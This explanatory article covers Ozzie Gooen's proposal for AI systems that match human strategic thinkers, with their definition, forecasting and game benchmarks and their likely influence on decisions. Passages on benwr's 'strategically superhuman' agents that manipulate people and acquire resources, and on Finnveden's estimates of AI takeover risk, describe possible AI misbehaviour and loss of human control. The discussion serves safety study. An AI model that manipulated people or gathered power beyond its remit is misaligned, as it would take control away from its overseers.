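# Ozzie Gooen's Proposal for AI Intellectuals

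## What Gooen means by an AI intellectual

An AI intellectual is hypothetical software that analyses large strategic questions and makes judgements about them at least as well as respected human thinkers do. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher and software developer, set out the idea in February 2025 in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*. He argued there that such systems are within reach and that too few people are trying to build them.

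Gooen started the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, in 2019. It worked on epistemics, which concerns how people, organisations or machines form beliefs and how well their methods work. He recalled in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that he mainly wanted to make software for researchers whose work might do a lot of good. QURI created Squiggle and maintained Guesstimate, both tools for making estimates with explicit uncertainty. He wound QURI down in June 2026 and left for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. Most of his writing appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and on LessWrong, where self-described rationalists discuss how to reason well. The essay reflects that audience in the trusted intellectuals he names, who are bloggers such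 as Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, along with top forecasters.

### The definition

Gooen lists four things an AI intellectual can do. It can conduct high-level strategic analysis, make complex judgements, provide insights comparable to those of human intellectuals, and engage in sophisticated research and decision-making. The four overlap a good deal, and he never says what makes a question strategic. His examples pin the idea down better. The people who do this work now are executives and management consultants, hedge fund managers, think tank researchers, professional critics, political strategists, academics, nonfiction authors and public intellectuals. An AI intellectual should be good at questions like these:

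- Which public companies would gain most from firing their chief executives?
- What strategic mistakes is Microsoft making, if the aim is to maximise its market value?
- Which systems of government do most for economic development?
- Which thirty health measures would do most people good?

Nobody can look up the answers to these questions. Each one draws on several fields, and most of them require a guess about what would have happened otherwise. They also differ in how much the answer depends on the asker's values. The Microsoft question includes a standard for judging answers, while another of Gooen's examples, how to allocate resources across different domains for the greatest positive impact, doesn't specify what counts as impact.

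Gooen wants AI intellectuals to be deeply trusted as well as capable, so that people respect their conclusions at least as much as those of the most credible human experts. The systems should earn this trust through a record of good judgement that people can check, not through authority or charisma. He also expects the first "full" AI intellectuals to be mediocre, which is in tension with a definition that requires them to match human intellectuals. The charitable reading is that human intellectuals vary a lot, and that early systems would match the weaker ones.

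Gooen wrote in a comment that AI intellectuals could be slow and fairly expensive, perhaps costing $10 an hour to talk to. They also do not have to be separate products, since the same abilities might arrive as part of more general AI.

### The thesis and the beliefs against it

Gooen argues that the project is neglected, because few groups are pursuing it; important, because better strategic thinking would help in many areas, including AI safety; tractable, because existing AI technology is good enough if people put targeted work into it; and relatively safe, because it needs no particularly frightening advance. Effective altruists routinely judge causes by the first three criteria, and Gooen adds safety.

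The claim that AI intellectuals are important is in some tension with the claim that they are neglected. If they were about to create enormous value, technology companies would have strong reason to build them, and the field would not stay neglected for long. Gooen addresses this by claiming only moderate importance. He argues that the systems would be very useful, but that people would be slow to recognize this and pay for them.

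Most of the essay consists of replies to six beliefs that he regards as mistaken, or potentially mistaken:

1. Making a trustworthy AI intellectual is incredibly hard.
2. Human thinkers have a "secret sauce" that AI cannot copy, at least before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.
3. AI intellectuals will be useless until the moment they become revolutionary.
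4. A trustworthy AI intellectual would transform the world almost at once.
5. A trustworthy AI intellectual is inherently dangerous.
6. Delegating decisions to AI means losing control.

Beliefs 1 to 3 concern whether anyone can build such a system and how progress would go, belief 4 how much it would change, and beliefs 5 and 6 safety. Gooen presents the essay as a collection of thoughts from several years and leaves hard data for later. His replies rely mostly on analogy, the progress of AI in other fields, and his own experience building tools. They support the project's plausibility much more than any particular forecast of its success.

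### The 2024 groundwork

Gooen took much of the proposal's framework from a long set of notes he published in June 2024 on forecasting and epistemics with large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on text). In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, the research organisation Forethought includes these notes among earlier work on the subject.

In the notes, Gooen defined an epistemic process as a set of procedures for doing analysis, often on a topic with a lot of uncertainty. The term covers both a journalist who does everything alone and a repeatable arrangement of many people and programs. In an LLM-based epistemic process, language models do most or all of the work. Gooen added that the models might do only about a tenth of the work at first, though such a process strictly falls outside his definition. He had in mind a process in which the models take on more of the work as they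 improve. Scaffolding is the software around the models, including databases, search tools and checks, that fits them to the task.

Gooen divided the AI intellectual into thirteen components and, for most of them, wrote a sample task that could serve as a test. Five of the components form the main workflow. He did not illustrate these five with an example, but the question about chief executives can serve as one.

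The system first collects company accounts, share prices, the terms of each chief executive's contract, and a record of past dismissals and what followed. Gathering data takes time and money, so a separate component chooses the next item to fetch based on which would add most to the estimate. Some relevant information will not be in any database. Gooen imagined a system that detects such gaps, emails a suitable expert and perhaps offers a fee for an answer.

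It uses the data to build a world model, Gooen's term for a stored set of assumptions about people, organisations and the world, many of them with probabilities attached. In this example, the model might include estimates of how much a company's results depend on its chief executive and how often a successor does better. The same estimates would be useful for a later question about Microsoft. Gooen proposed testing the world model by giving it to a forecasting system and measuring how accurate the system's forecasts become. He later began building something similar for AI safety. *Ozzie Gooen*, a 2026 profile from the Foresight Institute, lists his main project as LongtermWiki, a structured knowledge base of the field's organisations, debates and track records.

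Numeric modelling turns the assumptions into a calculation. Take a company worth $50 billion, with invented figures for the rest. Suppose a new chief executive has a 40% chance of raising its value by 8%, a 25% chance of lowering it by 6%, and otherwise makes no difference, and suppose the upheaval itself costs 1%. The expected gain from a dismissal is then

0.40 × 8% − 0.25 × 6% − 1% = 0.7%

or $350 million. Now move five percentage points of probability from the good outcome to the bad one:

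0.35 × 8% − 0.30 × 6% − 1% = 0%

The case for a dismissal no longer holds. The arithmetic is trivial, but the result depends entirely on probabilities that nobody can read off a balance sheet. Gooen thought one reasonable approach was to build several very different models and combine their answers.

Forecasting has to supply those probabilities, and for a decision they must be conditional. A board deciding whether to fire its chief executive needs forecasts of the company's value if it does and if it doesn't, though only one of the two will happen. A commenter on the 2024 notes singled out this step as doubtful. The commenter could imagine LLMs writing plain forecasting questions and answering them fairly accurately, but it seemed much harder to frame the options in a messy decision as conditional questions, judge them well and get the result into a live decision. Gooen answered that a forecast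 can be a function that returns a probability for whatever conditions the user enters. He said people are bad at producing these now, and he was optimistic that AI could do at least about as well. That is a fairly low bar, and his reply did not address the commenter's worry about live decisions.

The last step is to present the results, perhaps as a ranked list of companies with a range for each estimate and the main reasons behind it. Gooen wanted developers to test whether readers understand such output, since many people misread basic statistics.

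In 2024, Gooen advised against asking when LLMs would become better than people at research or forecasting, and preferred to ask what share of the work they were doing. His 2025 essay on AI intellectuals brings back the comparison with people and adds a requirement of trust. An AI intellectual could well run on an LLM-based epistemic process, but many such processes would not qualify as AI intellectuals. For example, Gooen expected AI forecasting to spread into project budgets and unusual insurance cases, but producing such estimates would not be enough to qualify.

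### Borderline cases

A forecasting bot does part of an AI intellectual's job. It can estimate the odds that a chief executive will be gone by December, but someone else chose the question, and the odds don't settle whether the company would be better off without that executive. But Gooen counts top forecasters among the intellectuals his own community trusts most, and a bot that also chose questions worth asking and explained its odds would come close to being an AI intellectual.

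Coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, fall outside the definition however good they get. Replying to a reader, Gooen imagined "idiot savants" that are superb at coding or finance and earn a lot of money, but still have poor epistemics in ways that matter. He thought large codebases were hard to build because of narrower problems, such as keeping enough context in memory. The boundary is not entirely clean, because the essay also cites AI's progress on elegant and maintainable code as evidence that it can do well where nobody can fully verify the answer. Taste in code is then a hint that broader judgement is attainable, though Gooen does not treat the two as the same.

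Research tools such as Elicit, Perplexity and Deep Research find sources and summarise them. Gooen places these tools at an early stage of a gradual development, when systems help with basic research and fact-checking. Such a tool could summarise what analysts have written about twenty chief executives, but an AI intellectual would also have to weigh the analysts' views against each other, name companies and defend the ranking.

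A system that carries out its own plans is hard to classify. Software might, for example, conclude that a chief executive should go, then buy shares and start a campaign among the other shareholders. Decision-making is one of Gooen's four abilities, and in 2024 he described a system that orders vitamin D supplements for its user, who may never look at the research behind the order. Yet when a reader of the 2025 essay worried about highly strategic AI, Gooen replied that great epistemic systems do not need much agency or power. Developers could restrict them to tool AI, which answers questions and does not act in the world on its own. These two positions are consistent only if an AI intellectual can act but does not have to. On that reading, the shareholder software would be an AI intellectual because of its analysis, and its developers could have left out the ability to campaign.

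### Superhuman agents and wise advisors

Gooen's idea is easy to confuse with that of "strategically superhuman" agents, to which action is essential. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, by the LessWrong writer benwr, appeared shortly before Gooen's essay and proposed that people worried about AI should watch for such agents, meaning AI agents that outdo the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills involved include predicting, persuading and manipulating people, building coalitions, and planning and acquiring resources over years. benwr wanted a milestone for danger, the point at which humanity could lose control of events, whereas Gooen was describing something he wanted people to build.

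Gooen objected that a small agent on his laptop, with hardly any money, would be no threat. benwr replied that the definition of "strategically superhuman" concerns action in a given situation, not reasoning alone. An agent on a laptop counts only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups, and an agent sealed inside a perfect simulation has no strategic power. So the same program could be an excellent AI intellectual on a laptop and become strategically superhuman only after someone gave it money, staff and freedom to act. Gooen said he was still confused, but agreed that a system with better-than-human strategy and $10 billion could do a fair amount of damage.

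Chris Leong's "wise AI advisors" are closer to Gooen's idea. In *Wise AI Wednesdays*, a series of posts on AI and wisdom, Leong contrasts advisors with agents that act directly in the world, and he leaves the acting to humans. He differs from Gooen on what makes an advisor worth listening to. In *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, Leong compared four methods and preferred imitation, in which developers choose people who seem wise and train a separate model to answer as each of them would. Developers can check such a model by asking the person it imitates, whereas finding out that a piece of advice was unwise may take years and cost a great deal. One of Gooen's proposed tests is similar, since it has AI predict what particular experts would say after deliberation. But Leong considers it an advantage that imitated advisors will disagree, because users will then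 treat each one with some skepticism, while Gooen wants a system that people can trust deeply.

Wisdom is also a different target from strategic analysis, though Leong deliberately keeps his definition loose. He writes in *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* that wisdom might not require especially powerful models, since the wisest people do not all have massive cognitive "firepower". *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) defines wisdom more exactly, as a set of strategies for problems that ordinary analysis can't solve, either because the values at stake share no common scale or because nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Some of these strategies are rules of thumb for the problem itself. Others, such as intellectual humility, are metacognitive, meaning that they govern which approach to use and when to distrust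 it. By this definition, Gooen's Microsoft question mostly calls for analysis, at least where the probabilities can be obtained. His question about allocating resources for the greatest impact also calls for wisdom, so a system that excelled at numeric modelling could still give a precise but bad answer.

In practice the projects overlap. Leong's *Potentially useful projects*, a list from June 2025, includes a group that would analyse strategically important questions with AI tools, which is very nearly what Gooen was asking for. Gooen placed AI intellectuals in the same cluster as Leong's advisors and hoped that the field would agree on its terms. More recent work has moved toward a possibility he mentioned in passing, that these abilities would appear in general AI systems. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) begins by noting that people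 increasingly go to such systems for advice, and discusses how the systems should behave when the decision is important.

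## Whether such a system can be built and tested

Gooen offers several short observations against the belief that an AI intellectual would be incredibly hard to make. Some are reasons to expect success, while others only weaken a reason to expect failure.

### The case for feasibility

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen points out that the writers and forecasters his own community trusts most work mainly from public information and have no special access. An AI system can read the same material, which supports his conclusion by removing one possible disadvantage. The argument is weaker for the hedge fund managers and political strategists on his list of professions, who often have private information. Gooen also says that the trusted writers stand out for their analysis. He finds it easy to imagine AI replicating that analysis, but whether it can is the question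 in dispute.

Gooen also sees no clear reason why strategy should be fundamentally harder than the large-scale software engineering, medical diagnosis and personalised teaching that AI already does. This analogy fails if strategy differs from those tasks in a relevant way, and skeptics say it does because strategic answers are hard to check.

The argument about executives is the weakest of the set. Gooen writes that most of them spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy, but cites no source. The figure is about right for chief executives. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria tracked 27 of them for *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018) and found that they spent 21% of their working time on strategy. Gooen infers that companies choose leaders for a long list of skills, so many important people may be unremarkable strategists whom AI could easily help or outdo. But how much time people spend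 on a task is a poor guide to how well they do it. Trial lawyers spend most of their hours outside court, yet clients still hire them for their work in court. Even if Gooen is right about executives, his argument only lowers the standard AI has to meet and doesn't show that AI can meet it.

Gooen's first-hand evidence comes from QURI, where he built Squiggle AI, a tool that uses language models to automate decision analysis. He was impressed by how much basic prompting and ordinary software improved the results. This is some evidence, but it is a developer's view of his own product, and a well-built estimate can still be wrong. He adds that people overrate their own judgement and so may dismiss a machine that disagrees with them. This might explain some of the skepticism, but the same bias could affect AI optimists.

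### The "secret sauce"

Gooen has heard several claims that human thinkers have something AI cannot copy. Some people say that AI can't handle deep uncertainty, come up with its own questions, have truly original ideas, generalise moral claims, or understand human values as well as individual humans do. Others say that AI always optimises for proxy metrics in a way that people don't. He answers them together, saying that he hasn't seen most of them rigorously argued and that one of them might turn out to be a limiting factor, though he would bet against it.

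This is a fair reply to people who offer a slogan as a proof, but it gives no positive reason to think the limits don't exist. Some of the claims have since become easier to judge. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to doubt that language models were the right tool for forecasting, partly because they seemed bad at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake, but the reason he gives for changing his mind is good. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the models now solve important open problems in mathematics. That makes it hard to maintain that AI can't have original ideas. It doesn't bear on the claim about deep uncertainty, because proofs are among the easiest things to check.

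### The problem of checking

Developers can train a model on huge numbers of coding and maths problems because a computer can mark each attempt. There is no such automatic check for a ten-year plan for Microsoft, so skeptics conclude that AI will keep improving at code and maths but lag at strategy.

Gooen answers by pointing to AI's progress on elegant, maintainable code, which computers can't fully grade either. The coding company Cognition has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The best model in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026 scored 49.1%, so AI has some of the taste that Gooen credited it with, but still falls well short. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan wrote in the same month of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Gooen's thesis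 could still hold, because it requires only that AI get good enough at open-ended work. But if the chasm is growing, progress in maths and coding is a bad guide to when that will happen. Code is also quicker to judge than strategy, because a maintainer can read a change and reject it the same day.

A reader called Sanjay asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how anyone would test such a system. He was open to the idea that a future AI could answer Gooen's sample questions faster and better than the people who handle them now, but he worried that without a test people might never gain enough confidence to use it. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult. He replied that people should be about equally suspicious of most humans, and predicted that the best AI systems would get mediocre results on new tests while most prominent humans would refuse to take them. That is probably true, and it helps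 in choosing between an untested AI and an untested pundit, but it doesn't establish whether the AI's answers should be believed.

Gooen proposes several tests and calls three of them strong: predicting what particular experts would say about a strategic question after deliberation, playing strategy-heavy games such as Civilization V, and forecasting. The expert test is quick because developers can ask the expert. But a perfect score shows only that the system matches the expert, mistakes included, so the test cannot identify a system that is better than the experts it predicts.

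Gooen's lighter tests are to check arguments for consistency and factual accuracy, compare answers from models with different sizes and computing budgets, check the mathematics, and require detailed reasons for unexpected claims. These tests are good at catching bad answers. For example, nobody should rely on a smaller model if a larger one keeps overturning its advice. But agreement between the two doesn't show that the advice is right, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same texts. A plan could also pass all these tests and still fail because of one bad guess about a competitor.

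In his reply to Sanjay, Gooen also listed minimum standards that he expects decent systems to meet:

- forecasting in many fields about as well as users of the forecasting site Metaculus who spend ten hours on each question
- few logical inconsistencies across extensive simulations
- a flag on every claim that users might not accept
- very low rates of invented facts
- extensive tests for bias in different situations
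- thorough attempts by other top AI systems to find faults
- predictions of how well the system will hold up against better AI intellectuals in 10 to 40 years
- full visibility of possible conflicts of interest

Most of these standards describe a careful and honest adviser. Only the forecasting standard compares the system's accuracy with people's on questions whose answers nobody yet knows, and it also has the most evidence.

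### Forecasting

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to a merger that goes through and 30% to a strike that never happens. The scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions are, as Gooen noted in 2024, so a forecaster can get a good score by answering easy ones.

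This weakness matters for ForecastBench, the main benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It mixes questions generated from data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction platforms. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi the one-sided p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions.

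Cassi's method is close to what Gooen had in mind in 2024. The software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. This is good evidence for his claim that targeted work on existing models is worthwhile.

The evidence on the human side of the comparison is much weaker. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them with a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable with time. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objects that the newer models and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute confirmed to Hatch that there was no overlap. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the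 superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone, although discussion and updating are essential to their method. It also raises the possibility that GPT-4.5 copied the market prices it was shown, since its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

Metaculus runs a better-designed contest, in which its professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions in the same season. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus also hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The table shows the average score per question of a team of leading bots against the professionals. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost.

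| Round | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave a 57% chance to something that happened, when the professionals gave it 70%. A score of −0.26 would be 69.8% against 70%. Wilson (2026) acknowledges in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap is far too small to show that either side is better (p = 0.935). The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten bots. Good Judgment wrote that the Metaculus professionals had led every contest "by a large margin", which fits the results up to mid-2025 but neither round of 2026.

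Gooen's forecasting standard therefore seems to be met, or nearly met, for questions that resolve within months. That is much more than skeptics would have conceded in early 2025. But Hatch is right that nobody has run the same contest with superforecasters on the sparse, messy problems that decision-makers bring to his firm. Metaculus does include politics and geopolitics, but forecasting a question that resolves by the end of the season is very different from judging a ten-year strategy.

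Decisions require conditional forecasts, and AI appears to be worse at these than at ordinary ones. The blogger Scott Alexander talked to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2026 and reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the institute had tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found AI significantly worse at them. The staff expected gradual improvement, thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters, and planned a new benchmark within months.

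Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Gooen asks, for example, which companies should fire their chief executives. Boards tend to do this when a company is already in trouble, so a forecaster may correctly predict poor results for companies that do it. A board that kept its chief executive because of this forecast would be wrongly treating the firing as the cause of the poor results. As a partial remedy, Alexander describes having the AI forecast many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but manageable for software. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander knew of no studies of how well it works.

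Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress, which is a problem for Gooen's proposal because he wants AI intellectuals to advise on AI safety. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI did solve one. One miss is weak evidence, since 5% events do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts he spoke to deny that forecasting AI progress poses a special problem.

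### Strategy games

Games let researchers avoid mistaking symptoms for causes, because they can load a saved game, change one decision and play on. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a clone of Civilization, to study causal forecasts this way.

*CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of strategic skill to the one Gooen proposed, and it uses Civilization V, the game he named. A language model chooses which kind of victory to pursue, which technologies and policies to adopt, and how much weight to put on aims such as expansion or attack. The game's built-in AI then moves the units. This is a good match for an AI intellectual, which would also set strategy and leave the execution to others. Over 307 games with seven models, the best combination of model and setup was rated 1503, against 1500 for the built-in AI's own strategist, and no combination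 was consistently better than that strategist. A version with most of its strategic choices blanked out or random was rated 1339, so the models' decisions clearly helped. In an earlier experiment by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), language models were also about level with the built-in AI.

Matching a rule-based program is a modest result for a system meant to think strategically, but these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and none of the results shows a ceiling on performance. It is more troubling for Gooen that scaffolding, the extra software around a model, can evidently make its strategy worse. When a weaker model condensed the state of the game into briefings, Kimi-K2.5 gained 67 points and Qwen-3.5 gained 75, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 99.

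The study also shows that strategy is hard to score even when there is a winner. Wins were so rare that the researchers trained other models to estimate each player's chances each turn. In about a quarter of the games used for this (146 of 551), they had to correct the standings because the eventual winner had not looked strongest over the whole game. If the winner fails to look strongest that often under fixed rules, a company's share price after five years is weak evidence about the advice it followed.

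An unrelated benchmark also named *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) had models play the whole game themselves in Civilization VI, with no built-in AI to carry out their plans. The models won 3 of 23 runs. They were advised to check every 20 turns how close rivals were to winning, but did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In 8 of 20 defeats that a check could have revealed in advance, the model didn't check during the final 20 turns. Models also carried out only 48% to 66% of their written near-term plans, though they may have had good reasons to drop some of the others. For an adviser that leaves action to humans, failing to ask for available information matters much more than poor follow-through, and this failure lends some support to the claim that AI can answer questions but not think of them.

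### Scoring a strategy years later

In the comments on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen suggested a deferred test for questions that no short-term forecast or game can cover. An AI or a person recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will score it. Forecasters predict that score now, so that people can compare strategies without waiting.

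Suppose a foundation must choose between two plans for spending its money on AI safety. Forecasters expect the future evaluator to give plan A 50 out of 100 and plan B 60, so the foundation picks B. Ten years later, the evaluator gives its actual score, and everyone can see how accurate the forecasters were.

Now suppose that those scores are what the plans deserve, but that there is a 30% chance that the evaluator will turn out to be biased towards plans like A and will give it 90. The best forecast of A's score becomes

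0.70 × 50 + 0.30 × 90 = 62

and plan A wins, 62 to 60. The forecasters have done their job perfectly and recommended the worse plan. With these figures, any chance of bias above 25% is enough. Gooen allows for waiting longer than ten years, until there is an AI good enough to trust with the evaluation, but someone would have to decide when that point had come. This is Sanjay's problem again, moved to a later date.

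The foundation also carries out only one plan, so the evaluator has to guess what the other would have achieved. The forecasters get no feedback for a decade, so users must trust them based on their record on shorter-term and quite different questions. Gooen's 2024 notes describe a more modest version that avoids some of these problems by using a fixed, existing AI system as the judge. Forecasters can feed this system imaginary news from the future to see how it would rule, which they can't do with an evaluator that hasn't been built yet. However, today's system might be a poor judge of strategy.

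### Options nobody has listed

All these tests start from a plan or question that somebody has already written. danspoko, the commenter on the 2024 notes who doubted that AI could frame messy decisions as conditional questions, thought that coming up with the plan or question was the hardest part. He gave the example of an American effort to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, which had failed for two decades under presidents of both parties. Suppose that forecasters put the chance of success within a year at 10%. A new ambassador then meets every member of parliament, although the agreement needs only the executive's signature, and tells them that the United States will owe them if they back it publicly. Within a year the government signs. The 10% forecast might have been reasonable, but it would not have helped anyone find the plan that worked.

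danspoko doubted that a language model would ever grasp enough of the context to invent such a plan, and proposed a contest. Humans and AI would each contribute options for a decision, and forecasters would judge the whole slate. Gooen conceded that some kinds of human invention would be hard to beat for some time. He thought that a lot of more generic strategic work, like that of some hedge fund researchers, could still be automated, and that forecasting systems are useful without having ideas of their own. This is a sensible reply, but it shrinks the claim. An AI intellectual that does the generic work would match many analysts, and would fall short of the people whom others admire for seeing what everyone else missed.

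The contest also has a flaw. Forecasters who had watched twenty years of failure might well have given the ambassador's plan poor odds too, and a duller option would then have won. The contest would work better in a game like Freeciv, where researchers could play out every proposed option from the same saved position.

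## Whether better advice would change decisions

In his 2024 notes, Gooen claimed that people who could forecast much better would make few foreseeable mistakes. Someone tempted by a chatbot companion could foresee that the relationship would probably do harm, and never start it. Voters could find out that one of two candidates was predictably terrible. If an AI company was about to do something dangerous, the danger would be more obvious to the company and everyone around it.

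The claim is close to true by definition, because a foreseeable mistake is one that a good enough forecaster would foresee. But a forecast prevents a mistake only if the right person believes it and is willing to act on it. Gooen's election example assumes that voters trust the prediction.

### The case for importance

In a comment on *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen suggested quickly obtaining the best available reasoning systems and using them to guide AI safety strategy. He suspects the field's current standard of strategy is fairly low, and can imagine near-term AI giving more trustworthy analysis than today's researchers do. Such a system might be excellent at choosing which safety research to prioritise even if it could not do the technical work.

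In his August 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden argued that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". The vast majority of powerful people don't want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the risk. His own probability of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. He makes a similar argument about human extinction.

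This is one researcher's subjective estimate, and it is conditional on people having accurate beliefs. An accurate adviser doesn't guarantee that. To use invented figures, say the risk of takeover is 20% if the people in charge misjudge it and 10% if they judge it correctly. If an AI intellectual makes it ten percentage points more likely that they judge it correctly, the risk falls by

0.10 × (20% − 10%) = 1 percentage point

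Reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would justify an enormous effort. But someone who hears that good beliefs halve the risk might expect a reduction ten times as large.

Accurate beliefs might not be enough either. The leaders of an AI company could accept that the risk is high and still go ahead because they expect a rival to do so if they don't. Such an error is not really unforced. Gooen's 2024 notes offer a partial answer by suggesting that more capable organisations should be better at coordinating and at avoiding such traps.

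Finnveden thinks political and self-serving pressures already distort people's beliefs and won't automatically go away, so he doesn't assume that good information will prevail by itself. He suggests starting early, because people are more willing to invest in a new method of finding the truth while they still expect it to support what they believe. For example, an AI company might agree today to consult an AI intellectual before every large training run, but refuse once it had heard that the system was likely to advise against the next one.

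### Why Gooen expects modest effects

Gooen's essay contains some of the best arguments against expecting too much from AI intellectuals. The first is that few people care about high-quality intellectual work. The most popular voices in his extended circles include Malcolm Gladwell and Elon Musk, and he thinks popular intellectuals are arguably much better at marketing than at research. Accuracy may even be a handicap, since a writer who doesn't worry about it can focus on sounding confident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that forecasting systems can do much better than most pundits, yet they are still niche. Gooen expects that many people would take a while to notice if AI made these systems 50% more accurate.

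He also doubts that ignorance is behind most bad decisions. Conventional wisdom is often decent, which leaves few chances to do much better. When leaders make a major decision badly, the cause is often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness, and someone was often already recommending the right move, so more correct advice wouldn't help much. Forecasting organisations have struggled to produce estimates that matter to a decision, and decision-makers often ignore the ones that do.

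These points complicate the unforced-errors argument. An AI intellectual could help a lot if leaders underestimate the risk of AI takeover because nobody has given them a credible estimate, but much less if they underestimate it because their company's value depends on building the next model. Gooen expects the rationalist and effective altruist communities to adopt AI intellectuals early, as they did prediction markets. But many people in those communities already worry about AI takeover, and Finnveden is mostly concerned about errors made by people outside them.

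### Cheap advice that nobody uses

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen gives a rough example of how little strategy may matter. Companies often do well because they have a monopoly or execute a long list of details well, so improving a company's big-picture strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. For a firm that makes $1 billion a year in profit, that is $5 million a year. Gooen guessed in a comment that an AI analysis equivalent to one Scott Alexander essay might cost $10 to $100. Even at $100 each, $5 million would pay for 50,000 of these analyses.

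One essay won't improve a firm's strategy by 20%, of course. Suppose it takes a thousand, at $100 each, for a total of $100,000. The firm still earns back fifty times its money in the first year. Now suppose there is only a 5% chance that management acts on any of it. The expected gain is

0.05 × $5 million = $250,000

which is two and a half times the cost. The firm should buy the analysis even though it will almost certainly ignore it.

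So if firms don't use such advice, the price is unlikely to be the reason. Senior people have to read the analysis, check it and persuade their colleagues, and their time costs far more than $100. Whoever approves a new strategy takes the blame if it fails, while most of the gain goes to shareholders. Sometimes the advice threatens the person who would have to commission it. For example, a chief executive has little reason to order a study of whether they should be fired, even if the answer would be worth a lot to the company. A hedge fund could trade on the answer, so it would have a strong reason to order the same study. This suggests that AI intellectuals would be adopted first by people who profit directly from being right.

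The 0.5% is only a guess, and Gooen made a rather different one in the comments, where he supposed that a firm developing AI might become 5% more effective per year if it had a 10% better strategist. Per unit of better strategy, that is twenty times the effect in the profit example, though the two guesses measure different things and so don't strictly conflict. Gooen offered both as reasons to expect limited gains, but 5% a year compounds to about 28% after five years, which would be a substantial lead over a close competitor.

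### AI-assisted governance

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI* (June 2024), Gooen argued that a small number of leaders in government and business have most of the influence, so improving their decisions should do more good than improving everyone else's. He proposed using AI to advise these leaders, monitor them for misconduct, help their organisations negotiate with each other, and write secure software for managers to rely on. He thought well-designed AI might ensure that a team of twenty people was 99.99% reliable in never taking a bribe or deliberately deceiving anyone, a standard that human oversight could hardly meet.

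AI companies would have to meet such standards before governments let them build more advanced systems. The process would go in rounds:

1. Companies improve their AI up to the permitted limit.
2. To meet the required standard of governance, they use that AI to build better oversight tools.
3. Regulators and auditors adopt some of the same tools.
4. Regulators review the results, revise the standards, and relax some restrictions if it looks very safe to do so.

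A commenter objected that several of these ideas were already possible in some form, but organisations didn't adopt them. The commenter wrote that it is very hard to get people at the top of an organisation even to put probabilities on useful statements that are easy to forecast. The commenter concluded that the main bottleneck was political and bureaucratic, that better technology would do little about it, and that progress would require tying the new practices to the incentives of influential people, perhaps through outside pressure.

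Gooen agreed that outside pressure seemed critical and said it might come from regulation, though he had described that route as "perhaps very unlikely". A government has to care about good governance before it will impose it on anyone else, so relying on regulation moves the political bottleneck from the company to the legislature.

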